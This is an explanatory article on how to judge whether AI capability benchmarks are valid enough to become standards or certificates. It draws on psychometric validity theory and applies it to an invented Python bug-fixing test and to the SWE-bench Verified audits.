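# Judging whether an AI capability evaluation is valid enough to standardise or certify

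## What a capability evaluation measures and what a certificate would claim

An AI capability evaluation is a test used to infer what an AI system can do from its results on a set of tasks. Developers publish these results when they release a model, buyers consult them when choosing one, and regulators have started to use them. Many of these tests began as benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that researchers share so that everyone scores systems the same way. Some could now become official standards, and systems that pass them could be certified. Before that happens, somebody has to judge whether the scores mean what readers will take them to mean. Psychologists and educational researchers call this problem validity and have argued over it for a century, and the vocabulary for judging AI tests comes largely from them.

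### From task to claim

Suppose a team wants to know whether a system can fix reported bugs in unfamiliar Python software without human help. The team collects 200 sound tasks from 20 repositories, each of which stores the code of one software project. Each task consists of a bug report and a copy of the code as it was before the fix. The model receives these through a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets limits on time or cost. It reads files, edits them and submits a changed version. A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Here the grader is a program that runs checks the model never saw, but in other evaluations it is a person with a marking scheme or a second AI model. The system succeeds on 170 of the 200 tasks, and its score of 85% passes the proposed mark of 80%.

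So far, the team has only a record that this system, in this harness, solved 170 of these 200 tasks. Anyone with the logs can confirm it. The claim that "the system can fix reported bugs in unfamiliar Python software without human help" is much broader, because it covers repositories that nobody sampled and bugs that nobody has reported yet. A buyer wants assurance of the broader claim, which the 85% success rate does not establish.

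Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that broad claims about AI, such as claims of general reasoning ability, often rest on narrow tests like graduate-level exam questions. Their brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which even experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. The brief rates how well the same high score would support three claims. The score mostly supports the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To extend that claim to specialised science in general, a developer would also need to test other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and include open-ended questions. The claim that the system can reason generally at graduate level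 is largely unsupported, and would require tests of varied kinds of reasoning, comparison with established reasoning tests, and tasks from outside science. The researchers describe their ratings as subjective, so another panel might rate the middle claim higher, though it is hard to see how one could reverse the order.

### Why a capability is a construct

Testers can't measure the ability to fix bugs directly, as they could measure a table with a tape. They see particular fixes and infer the ability from them. An attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly is called a construct.

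The term "construct" comes from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described a construct as an attribute that a tester postulates in people and assumes to show in their test performance. Its meaning lies in statements that a person with the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a stated probability. Such statements fit AI systems well enough. In a hypothetical example, a system with the ability to fix software bugs will, given a bug report and an unfamiliar Python repository, produce a working fix with probability *p*. This assumes that the attribute stays with the system from one situation to the next, which testers have to show because an AI system's results can shift with the harness.

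The border between constructs and physical quantities has moved over time, and Cronbach and Meehl use temperature as their example. The idea of temperature began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. A column of mercury does not obviously measure hotness, but its expansion matched what people felt, different observers read it alike, and it revealed regularities that touch could not, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. Kinetic theory later explained the connection between mercury and heat. By then, the human sense of warmth, originally the check on the thermometer, was considered much less reliable than the thermometer itself. AI testers can often get observers to agree on a reading, but they have no comparably established theory to explain why a model that repairs one set of bugs should repair another.

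Constructs also differ in how far they go beyond observed behaviour. Some, such as bug-fixing in Python, are mostly descriptive and require little more than extrapolating from observed behaviour to more behaviour of the same kind. Others, such as "general reasoning", postulate hidden processes. This difference matters when choosing what to certify, because a descriptive claim depends on fewer inferences that could be wrong.

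A shared definition has to come first. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two researchers, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. In the invented example, one buyer may think "without human help" allows the system a single clarifying question, and another may not. A standard can make them agree on the wording, but until it does, they will read the same 85% as evidence about different abilities.

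### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score would be if someone ran, sampled or graded the test again. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct. Suppose that every bug report in the invented test quoted the corrected line of code. A system that copied the line into the right file might score 85% on two different days and again with a different grader. The test would be highly reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of finding and fixing bugs, because the system would only have to copy the fix. A score that varies widely from run to run cannot support much of a claim either.

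Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction about coaching schoolchildren. If coaching improves pupils' intellectual work in school, their test scores should rise too, but if it improves only their test-taking, the same rise counts against the test. AI developers train models on tasks that resemble published tests, so a rising score alone cannot show whether a model has become more capable or only better at those tests.

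Cronbach and Meehl thought validity could rarely be expressed as a single number that a standards body could compare with a threshold, and a small calculation of theirs shows why. Their example is a supposed test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, the two tests share 16% (0.40 squared) of their variance, the spread in people's scores. At least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance therefore has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then creativity explains at least 36% of the variance. This lower bound is tentative, because the overlap might come from some irrelevant part of the laboratory problem. The true share seems to lie between 36% and 84%. More studies would narrow the range, but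 the final judgement must also weigh different kinds of evidence, and Cronbach and Meehl did not expect that to become entirely a matter of arithmetic.

### How the idea of validity changed

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to decide what publishers should investigate before releasing a test, and it divided validation into four types. Predictive validation compares scores with an outcome measured later outside the test, and concurrent validation compares them with an outside outcome measured at about the same time. Content validation shows that the items fairly sample a defined field. Construct validation, a new type, was for attributes that neither a single outcome nor a list of content could adequately define.

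The method resembles testing any scientific theory. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what it measures. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more evidence. In the example, scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The first two results fit anxiety, and the weakness of the other correlations makes ambition an unlikely explanation. If a prediction had failed, the fault could have been in the test, the theory of anxiety or the study's design, and the investigator would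 have needed new data to justify any repair. Later writers built on Cronbach and Meehl's conclusion that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Having four types had a drawback, because test-makers could pick the one that suited them. As Shepard (2016), an education researcher, recounts, reforms that began in the 1970s rejected the habit of matching one type of validity to one type of test, such as content validity to achievement tests. The psychologist Samuel Messick gave the unified view its best-known form in 1989 and 1995. For him validity was a single overall judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations and the actions that people base on scores. He kept six aspects of the evidence in view:

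- content, or whether the tasks represent the construct;
- substance, or whether test takers actually go through the processes that the theory supposes;
- structure, or whether the parts of the score relate to one another as they should;
- generalisability across tasks, groups and settings;
- external relations with other measures;
- the consequences of using the test.

A strong showing on one aspect does not excuse a gap in another.

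This view passed into the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A slide history from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) traces the editions from 1954. The 1985 edition moved toward a single concept of validity, and the 1999 edition tied validity and reliability to the interpretation of scores for an intended use rather than to the test itself. The current edition, from 2014, keeps that position and defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The three associations call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In June 2026, NCME's *President’s Message* (2026) reported that a revision was on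 track for public comment in early fall.

Under this definition, each use of a score has to be justified separately. In the invented example, good evidence might support using the 85% to decide which of two systems a firm should try out on its own code. The same evidence might fall well short of justifying letting the system change live software without anyone reviewing its work.

Some measurement theorists argue that whether a score reflects an ability and whether anyone should act on it are separate questions, and that using the single word "validity" for both has held the field back. Shepard replies that the two form one idea rather than a sequence of steps, because designers already build a test around a context of use. The dispute matters less for certification because an issuer has to answer both questions anyway, though the critics are right that it helps to know which of them a test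 has failed.

### Standards, certificates and accreditation

People often run together four things that need quite different support.

| | What it is | In the invented example | What it needs from validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice standard | A standard for how evaluators design, run and report evaluations, without fixing the test itself | A rule that anyone who tests bug-fixing must state the capability, the harness and the intended use | Rules that make evaluators set out their evidence; following them does not show that a given test is valid |
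| Test standard | A standard that fixes a particular test: its tasks, procedure and scoring | The 200 tasks, harness and grader, published as the agreed method | Evidence, before publication, for the stated interpretation and use |
| Certificate | A formal statement by an authorised body that a system met a stated requirement | A statement that one version of one system solved at least 80% of the tasks | The same evidence, and a reason to think that the pass mark falls in the right place |
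| Accreditation of a laboratory | A formal statement that a laboratory is competent to do certain tests | A statement that a laboratory can run the bug-fixing test properly | Very little, once the test is a recognised standard method |

Recent American guidance belongs in the first row. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST asks evaluators to specify the construct and how they will use the results. A second draft, released in August, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An evaluator could follow either document faithfully and still produce a poor test of bug-fixing.

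In the international vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, the issuer of a certificate states that specified requirements have been shown to be met. This assurance is not by itself a legal guarantee. A certificate from the invented test would therefore claim only that a system reached 80% under set conditions, but buyers will read it as "this system can fix our bugs". Whether that reading is justified depends on the validity evidence behind the requirement, and the certificate adds nothing to that evidence. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes that the best-known certificates concern management systems, for instance under the quality standard ISO 9001. Such a certificate covers how a company organises its work, not what its AI model can do.

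Accreditation applies one level up, to the body that does the testing. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* says it covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The usual standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, which distinguishes validating a method from verifying it, a distinction that matters a great deal for AI. European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods* explains that a laboratory must validate methods it developed itself, non-standard methods, and standard methods it has modified or used outside their intended scope. If it uses a standard method as written, it only has to verify the method, which means showing that it can carry it out properly. Validation also requires, in the definition that NIST's *Validation* quotes, that the requirements be adequate for an intended use, so a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water must be validated again before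 anyone uses it on human blood serum.

This arrangement makes sense for chemistry, where a published method usually has a long record behind it. With the spoiled bug-fixing test, it would fail even if everyone followed the rules. The laboratory would verify that it runs the 200 tasks correctly, the accreditation body would confirm the laboratory's competence, and the certifier would report the score accurately, but none of them would be responsible for noticing that the bug reports reveal the answers. Whoever adopts the test standard is responsible for catching that flaw before adopting it.

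The order of work therefore matters more in certification than in research. A weak benchmark misleads its readers, but they can drop it as soon as a critic exposes the flaw. Once a weak test is certified, legislators may write it into rules, purchasing departments into contracts and developers into their release decisions, and each of them would have to act to remove the error. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk, and they warn of false confidence in unsafe systems and needless limits on safe ones. Cronbach and Meehl's rule for psychological tests applies here with little change. The burden of proof is on the test, and an unpublished test should stay in research use until there is some evidence of its validity.

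## Stating the claim and defining the capability

If a test has to be shown to be valid, somebody first has to write down the claim it is meant to support. A usable statement covers what the claim is about, what it asserts, how people will use it, and what evidence would justify inferring it from a score. Writing this takes little work compared with running a model on hundreds of tasks, but many benchmark authors still skip part of it, and a certifier who takes over their test then has to guess what it was for.

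### Criteria and constructs

Salaudeen and colleagues begin with what the claim is about, because that determines most of the evidence it needs. The claim may be about a criterion, which a tester can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in one linear algebra textbook. Or it may be about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which a tester cannot observe directly. Suppose a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One developer concludes that the system will also answer the textbook questions accurately, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. A tester can check the first conclusion by setting the textbook questions and counting the right answers. Doing so cannot settle the second, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad results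 provide little evidence of these.

The team could likewise make several claims from the 85% in the invented bug-fixing test, and each would need its own evidence. It might claim only that the system would solve about 85% of further tasks of the same kind. The team measured this criterion, so it mainly has to show that the tasks cover what they should and that the result holds in every setting the claim includes. It might instead claim that the system will fix a similar share of the bugs on one firm's list. Because this is a different criterion, the team would have to show that test scores predict results on such lists.

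The claim that the system has the ability to fix reported bugs in unfamiliar Python software is about a construct, the kind of claim for which Salaudeen and colleagues require the most evidence. They want the structural and external evidence from Messick's list, including signs that the score does not track something unrelated, such as memorisation. The team would also need a map of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable results, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. AI research still lacks an explicit network of this kind.

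### From "good at coding" to a definition

"Good at coding" is too loose to test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework that social scientists use to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. It has four levels:

- the background concept, which is the whole range of things that people mean by a term;
- the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition, with the observable signs that count towards it (the indicators) and a rule for combining them;
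- the measurement instruments, which are the tools for obtaining values, such as tasks, graders and marking schemes;
- the measurements themselves.

Researchers work down the levels, then check whether the results fit the definition and whether the definition fits what they wanted to measure.

The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. The researchers first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then define "demeaning" by patterns that a reader can spot, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and decide to add up how often each pattern occurs. They recruit annotators and write guidelines only after that. Somebody with a disability could object, without reading any code, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". An auditor might later find a software fault that drops one pattern from the total.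 The first mistake is in the definition and the second is in the instrument, so they have to be corrected separately.

AI researchers often build a test for a capability without first defining the capability precisely. Wallach and colleagues give the example of mathematical reasoning. The description of the MATH benchmark refers to "problem-solving abilities", while that of FrontierMath refers to "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research". People cite results on both as evidence of mathematical reasoning, though a system could improve at one and not the other. Scores on some mathematics tests also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning.

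In the invented example, the team defines the capability as follows: given a written report of a fault in a Python project and a copy of the project's code, the system changes the code so that the fault no longer occurs and whatever worked before still works. The team then spends most of its effort on clarifying ambiguous words. "Reported" limits the claim to faults that a user has described, which excludes finding unknown ones. "Unfamiliar" means that the model did not see the fix during training. "Without human help" means that nobody sends the system anything after the bug report, not even the answer to a question, although a developer may review the finished change. The definition covers projects that run on one ordinary computer and have automated checks. It excludes new features, security audits, other programming languages and the tidiness of the code. The indicator for each task is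 whether the fix works, and the team combines the indicators into the percentage of tasks solved.

The team also has to state which system it tested and under what conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what to record. A system's identity includes its name, its version and any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Its operating context includes its settings, tools and hardware, how the tester accessed it, and its inference budget, which limits how much text or how many queries it may use. The bug-fixing team might allow one two-hour attempt per task, with a command line and no internet access. If a buyer gives the same model a whole day and a web browser, the 85% result may not hold.

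### What a higher score means

Even an agreed definition leaves open how a percentage relates to an ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation assumes a theory of capability, an account of how an ability produces right and wrong answers, and that evaluators should state theirs. The usual unstated choice is classical test theory, in which an observed score *φ* is a true score *θ* plus random error *ε*:

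*φ* = *θ* + *ε*

The errors average zero and do not depend on ability, so the tester averages the results. Item response theory instead treats ability as a hidden quantity. In its common form, the chance of a correct answer is σ(*aθ* − *b*), where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ converts any number into a probability. Two systems with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore receive different ability estimates if one fails on questions that separate systems more sharply.

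Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a set of skills. In one version, a system that has every skill a task requires will solve it except for occasional slips, and a system that lacks any of them will solve it only by a lucky guess. Suppose, in the invented example, that slips happen on 5% of tasks and lucky guesses succeed on 10%. If 24 of the 200 tasks required tracing a fault across several files, a system that lacked only that skill would score about 85%, because 95% of the other 176 plus 10% of the 24 is about 170. Under classical test theory, the 85% is only an average. Under the skills model, the same results mean that the system almost always fixes most kinds of bug and almost never fixes one kind. A buyer whose software has many faults that span several files would want to know which interpretation is right.

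Jo and Wilson tested several measurement theories on seven openly available models and eight language tasks, with more than one wording of each question. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. Two versions of the skills approach differed more. When the researchers added a skill called world knowledge, their estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, although the models' answers had not changed. The estimates rose because poor results on recommending films now counted partly against world knowledge. The researchers drew up the list of skills themselves as a demonstration, so the experiment does not show which skills the models really have. A certifier who wanted to report separate skills would have to justify the list.

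All these theories come from tests of people, and they treat errors as random. An AI system's results also shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the earlier text in a conversation, and adding more tasks in the same style does not remove such a shift. Jo and Wilson therefore propose an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, and which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed. Where they can, evaluators also check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory. The bug-fixing team would write on its card that a higher score means a higher average success rate on tasks like these, and that the team makes no claim about separate skills.

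### The argument from score to decision

The team still has to connect its result, 170 solved tasks, to the decision it will inform. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) offers a method from educational testing. The tester first writes an interpretation/use argument, which sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test responses to the proposed use. The tester then judges whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. Each inference starts from the conclusion of the one before it, so a false assumption early on undermines everything after it.

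Kane discusses four inferences. Scoring goes from the test taker's performance to a score, and assumes the score captures what mattered in that performance. Generalisation goes from performance on these tasks to performance on all the tasks the test represents, and assumes the sample is fair and large enough. Extrapolation goes from the test to performance outside it, and assumes the test resembles real conditions closely enough. Decision goes from expected performance to an action, and assumes the consequences of acting on the score are acceptable. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing by simulation, gives typical evidence for most of these. For instance, rater training supports scoring, a sampling plan supports generalisation, and an authentic setting supports extrapolation.

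In the invented example, the intended use is that a firm lets the system draft fixes and a developer reviews each one before release. The full validity argument is then:

| Inference | Conclusion | Assumption | Evidence the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The system fixed 170 of the 200 bugs | The hidden checks accept working fixes and reject faulty ones | Developers' own verdicts on a sample of accepted and rejected fixes |
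| Generalisation | It would fix about 85% of the bugs that the definition covers, under the same conditions | The 200 tasks fairly represent those bugs, and the result would repeat | A sampling plan, repeat runs and a margin of error |
| Extrapolation | It will fix a similar share of the reported bugs in firms' own Python projects | Firms' bugs, reports and working conditions resemble those in the test | Results on firms' own bugs, next to the test scores |
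| Decision | A firm may let a system that scores at least 80% draft fixes for review | Reviewers catch most faulty fixes, and the rest cost less than the system saves | Records of reviewers' errors, review time and the cost of faulty fixes |

Laying the argument out this way helps to locate a flaw. In the spoiled version of the test, the bug reports gave away the fix. The scoring assumption still holds because the copied fixes work. Generalisation also holds if it extends only to other tasks with the same flaw. Extrapolation fails because users who report a bug to a firm do not usually know how to fix it.

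The method doesn't specify how strong each piece of evidence must be. Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, but they ask for more validity when the stakes are higher. A firm that wanted to release fixes without review would need stronger evidence for the decision inference, but not for the first three inferences.

### Claims that a system cannot do something

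The bug-fixing argument supports a claim that a system can do something. Regulators sometimes want assurance that a system cannot do something, such as break into computer networks, and that is much harder to provide. One documented success, with no human help and no leaked answer, proves that a system can fix at least one bug, but a failure proves only that the system did not fix the bug with the harness, prompts and budget used in the test.

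Suppose that a second invented system solves none of the 200 tasks. If it had a 1.5% chance of success on each attempt, it would still fail all 200 about one time in twenty, so the result cannot confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts and could tell when one had worked would have a 78% chance of at least one success. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which Phuong and colleagues repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to do them on any one try.

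Running more tasks reduces statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't help if the harness limited the model on every task. A model may fail because it cannot open a large file, runs out of time, gives its answer in the wrong format, or refuses a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Evidence that a model cannot do something must therefore include a serious effort to draw the capability out, which evaluators call elicitation. Testers would try several harnesses and prompts, better tools, a larger budget, many attempts at each task, and perhaps further training on similar tasks. They would read the logs to see whether the failures came from a missing ability or from something easier to fix. They could also check their own skill by applying the same methods to a model that has the ability but performs poorly in a basic harness. If that model's score does not rise, a score of zero for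 the model being tested is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Developers also have an incentive to set the system up well when they need a high score, and badly when they need a low one. An outsider who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the testers made too little effort to draw it out. Even thorough elicitation leaves out methods that nobody has invented yet. When a system fails a task, certifiers can honestly state at most that testers who made a described effort, on a given date, did not get the system to do it.

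### How benchmark authors support their claims

Published benchmarks rarely come with an argument as complete as the one above. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, screened them down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

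The reviewers found definitions in 78.2% of the papers and judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), describes the finding more loosely, as around half of the benchmarks aiming to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. But a clear definition can still be contested, as the one for bug-fixing might be.

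The evidence behind the tasks and results was thinner. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain and another 27.0% relied on it in part, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors intended appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want counted as evidence. In 35.2% of the papers, the benchmark was compared with others of its kind, and in 32.4% with human performance.

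These percentages are approximate. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and the two codings agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, so it does not show whether the evaluations that developers and government institutes use now are any better. A standards body can still conclude that publication at a leading conference is weak evidence that a benchmark is ready to become a test standard.

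### When nobody agrees on a definition

One possible objection to defining a capability for a standard is that many definitions are contested. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers, for example, have not agreed on what reasoning is. A standards body that picked one definition would be deciding a question these researchers have not resolved, and developers would then build their systems to fit that definition.

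Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a test that does not adequately measure reasoning may still support a more modest claim. If Olympiad scores reliably predict scores in college linear algebra, a college can use them to make that prediction without knowing whether they reflect reasoning or pattern recognition. Bean and colleagues add that, even without a full definition of reasoning, authors can usefully state what does not count as reasoning, such as repeating a memorised answer.

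Even if the claim is only that test scores predict later results, someone has to know why the two have matched so far to say whether they will still match for a new kind of model. Jo and Wilson make a related point to people who care only whether benchmarks predict real outcomes. They accept that outcomes may be the final test of a benchmark, but argue that an explicit theory makes it clearer what the benchmark does and does not predict.

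The certificate's title must also state the narrower claim. A body that tests linear algebra and issues a "reasoning certificate" is again making a claim it cannot support. In the invented example, the team would leave "good at coding" out of the title and certify only the ability to fix reported bugs in unfamiliar Python software, under the conditions it wrote down. The certificate would then not depend on which programmers are right about what good coding is.

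## Checking that the tasks represent the capability

The bug-fixing team has defined the ability and made an argument linking scores to the decision, but it still has to show that its tasks require that ability and little else. Measurement specialists call this content evidence, and most of it comes from people reading the tasks closely rather than from running models.

A set of tasks can misrepresent a capability in two ways, which Messick called construct under-representation and construct-irrelevant variance. Under-representation means that the tasks leave out part of the capability. For example, a bug-fixing test made up of one-line corrections does not measure whether a system can fix faults that span several files. Irrelevant variance means that something other than the capability raises or lowers the scores. In AI tests, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, which can lead a capable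 system to solve the wrong problem; faulty graders, which reject good answers or accept bad ones; shortcuts, which let a system succeed without the capability; and contamination, where the model was exposed to the tasks or answers before the test.

### How the faults show in the data

Scores come only from the tasks in an evaluation, so they don't show whether relevant kinds of task are missing. Testers find these gaps by sorting the tasks into kinds and comparing the number of each kind with the work that the claim covers.

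The other faults do show up in test results, but mostly in the results for individual tasks, which developers seldom publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish these results by default, and introduces a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. With such data, a tester can calculate each task's difficulty (the share of systems that solve it) and its discrimination (how well it separates stronger systems from weaker ones). If systems that do well on the rest of the test tend to fail a task that weaker systems pass, the tester should check the answer key first.

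When a task's wording is ambiguous, several systems often fail with the same answer, because they chose the same reasonable reading and the grader expected another. An over-strict grader tends to reject quite different solutions at the same point. Strict formatting rules can even push a model's score below random guessing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model gets no credit on a set of multiple-choice science questions if it does not write its answer in the required form. Signs of a shortcut include a system still passing after the tester removes information needed to solve the task, or logs showing that it never opened the faulty file. Some answers are also easy to guess. In the forum discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who had written problems for that benchmark thought they varied greatly in how easy their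 answers were to guess.

The classic sign of contamination is a drop in performance on tasks that the model cannot have seen. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes a test by Narayanan and Kapoor in which OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces programming problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones published later. Performance may also drop because the newer tasks are harder, so a tester should check how people, or a model with more recent training data, do on both sets.

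### Designing tasks from the claim

The standard method for avoiding these faults is evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Designers first state what they want to claim about the test taker, then decide what observable work would support or undermine that claim, and only then create situations that bring out such work. In the invented example, the claim is that the system can fix bugs, as the team defined bug fixing, and the supporting evidence is a code change that meets the definition. Each task therefore needs a real user's report, a whole project rather than a single function, and checks for both the fault and any new damage. A reviewer can question any feature of a task that has no such reason behind it.

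Many benchmark authors start instead from existing material. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reviewed about 110 critical studies, one of which found that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

The bug-fixing team begins with a domain analysis, a study of the work that the claim covers. It draws a random sample of 2,000 bug reports that Python projects closed in the past year, has developers sort them by kind of fault, and asks several firms whether they see a similar mix of faults. It then uses the results to write a blueprint, which lists the types of task and the weight of each. All the figures below are invented.

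| Kind of fault | Weight in the blueprint | Tasks in the pool | Sound tasks after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result from one function | 45% | 99 | 93 |
| Crash on unusual input | 25% | 55 | 52 |
| Fault that runs through several files | 15% | 33 | 24 |
| Conflict with another package | 15% | 33 | 31 |
| Total | 100% | 220 | 200 |

The meaning of a score depends on how its parts are weighted. This team weights each fault by how often it occurs, but it could have given more weight to the faults that cost firms the most. Roig's benchmark for office tasks, built for the company Kamiwaza AI, has 19 question templates in seven categories, and three of the templates test whether a system packages its answer in the requested format. With equal weights, about 16% of the score depends on formatting. A buyer might or might not want formatting to count that much, but can at least see its share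 in the published table.

The team then samples tasks at random within each row of its blueprint, taking 11 from each of the 20 repositories so that no project dominates. Six developers who did not write the tasks rate them without seeing one another's ratings or any model's results. They rate each task's relevance to the definition from 1 to 4, and judge whether the bug report contains enough information and whether the hidden checks require anything a reader could not infer from the report. A common summary of the relevance ratings is the share of raters who give a 3 or 4. If only three of the six do so, the team rewrites or drops the task. The developers also review the whole set and list what is missing, because rating tasks one at a time cannot reveal gaps.

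The team next runs a pilot, first confirming that the original code fails the hidden checks and the known fix passes them. The team also asks a developer who has not seen the checks to write a fix, since checks that accept only the known fix may be testing its details rather than whether the bug is gone. Several systems of different strength then attempt the tasks, and reviewers read the logs of failures and of suspicious passes, such as a pass within seconds on a task that took developers a day.

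Reviewers need to read some ordinary passes too. With 170 passes out of 200, eleven wrongly accepted fixes would put the true result below the 80% mark. If reviewers pick 60 passes at random and find none wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the passes, or about eight at most, are wrong.

### SWE-bench and its human-filtered version

SWE-bench, the real benchmark that the invented test most resembles, has been through most of these steps, though in a different order. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released it in 2023. They collected bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub, along with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved each one. A system receives the report or request and the code as it was before the pull request. To pass, its changes must make the tests that failed before the original fix succeed,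 without breaking tests that already passed. The system does not see any of these tests.

The tests came from the pull requests, where developers had written them to check one particular change, not every possible solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine learning library scikit-learn, where a user reported that the software ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the system could not see.

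OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to filter the tasks. Each had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on how vague its report was and how unfairly its tests treated valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total, including tasks with other problems, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect after removing impossible tasks.

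This is a good model of independent rating, but it mainly addressed whether the tasks were fair to the system. Developers could mention in a comment that a test was easy to pass with a bad fix, but they did not rate how well tests caught bad fixes. The filter also did not correct gaps in what the tasks covered. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five projects. About 87% were bug fixes, and annotators had judged that around 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Filtering for clear reports had probably made the tasks less typical of real work, since engineers often have to work from vague ones.

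Brand and Denain also disagree with critics who treat a suggested fix in a bug report as a leak. They consider such hints a normal part of the work, because many open-source projects ask users for them. Both sides can be right, depending on what the test is used to claim. Suggested fixes belong in a test of open-source maintenance, but they undermine a claim about fixing firms' own bugs, as in the spoiled version of the invented test.

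Developers soon began routinely reporting SWE-bench Verified results when they released leading models. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified*, an academic leaderboard, states that software engineers validated every task as "non-problematic".

### The audits of 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

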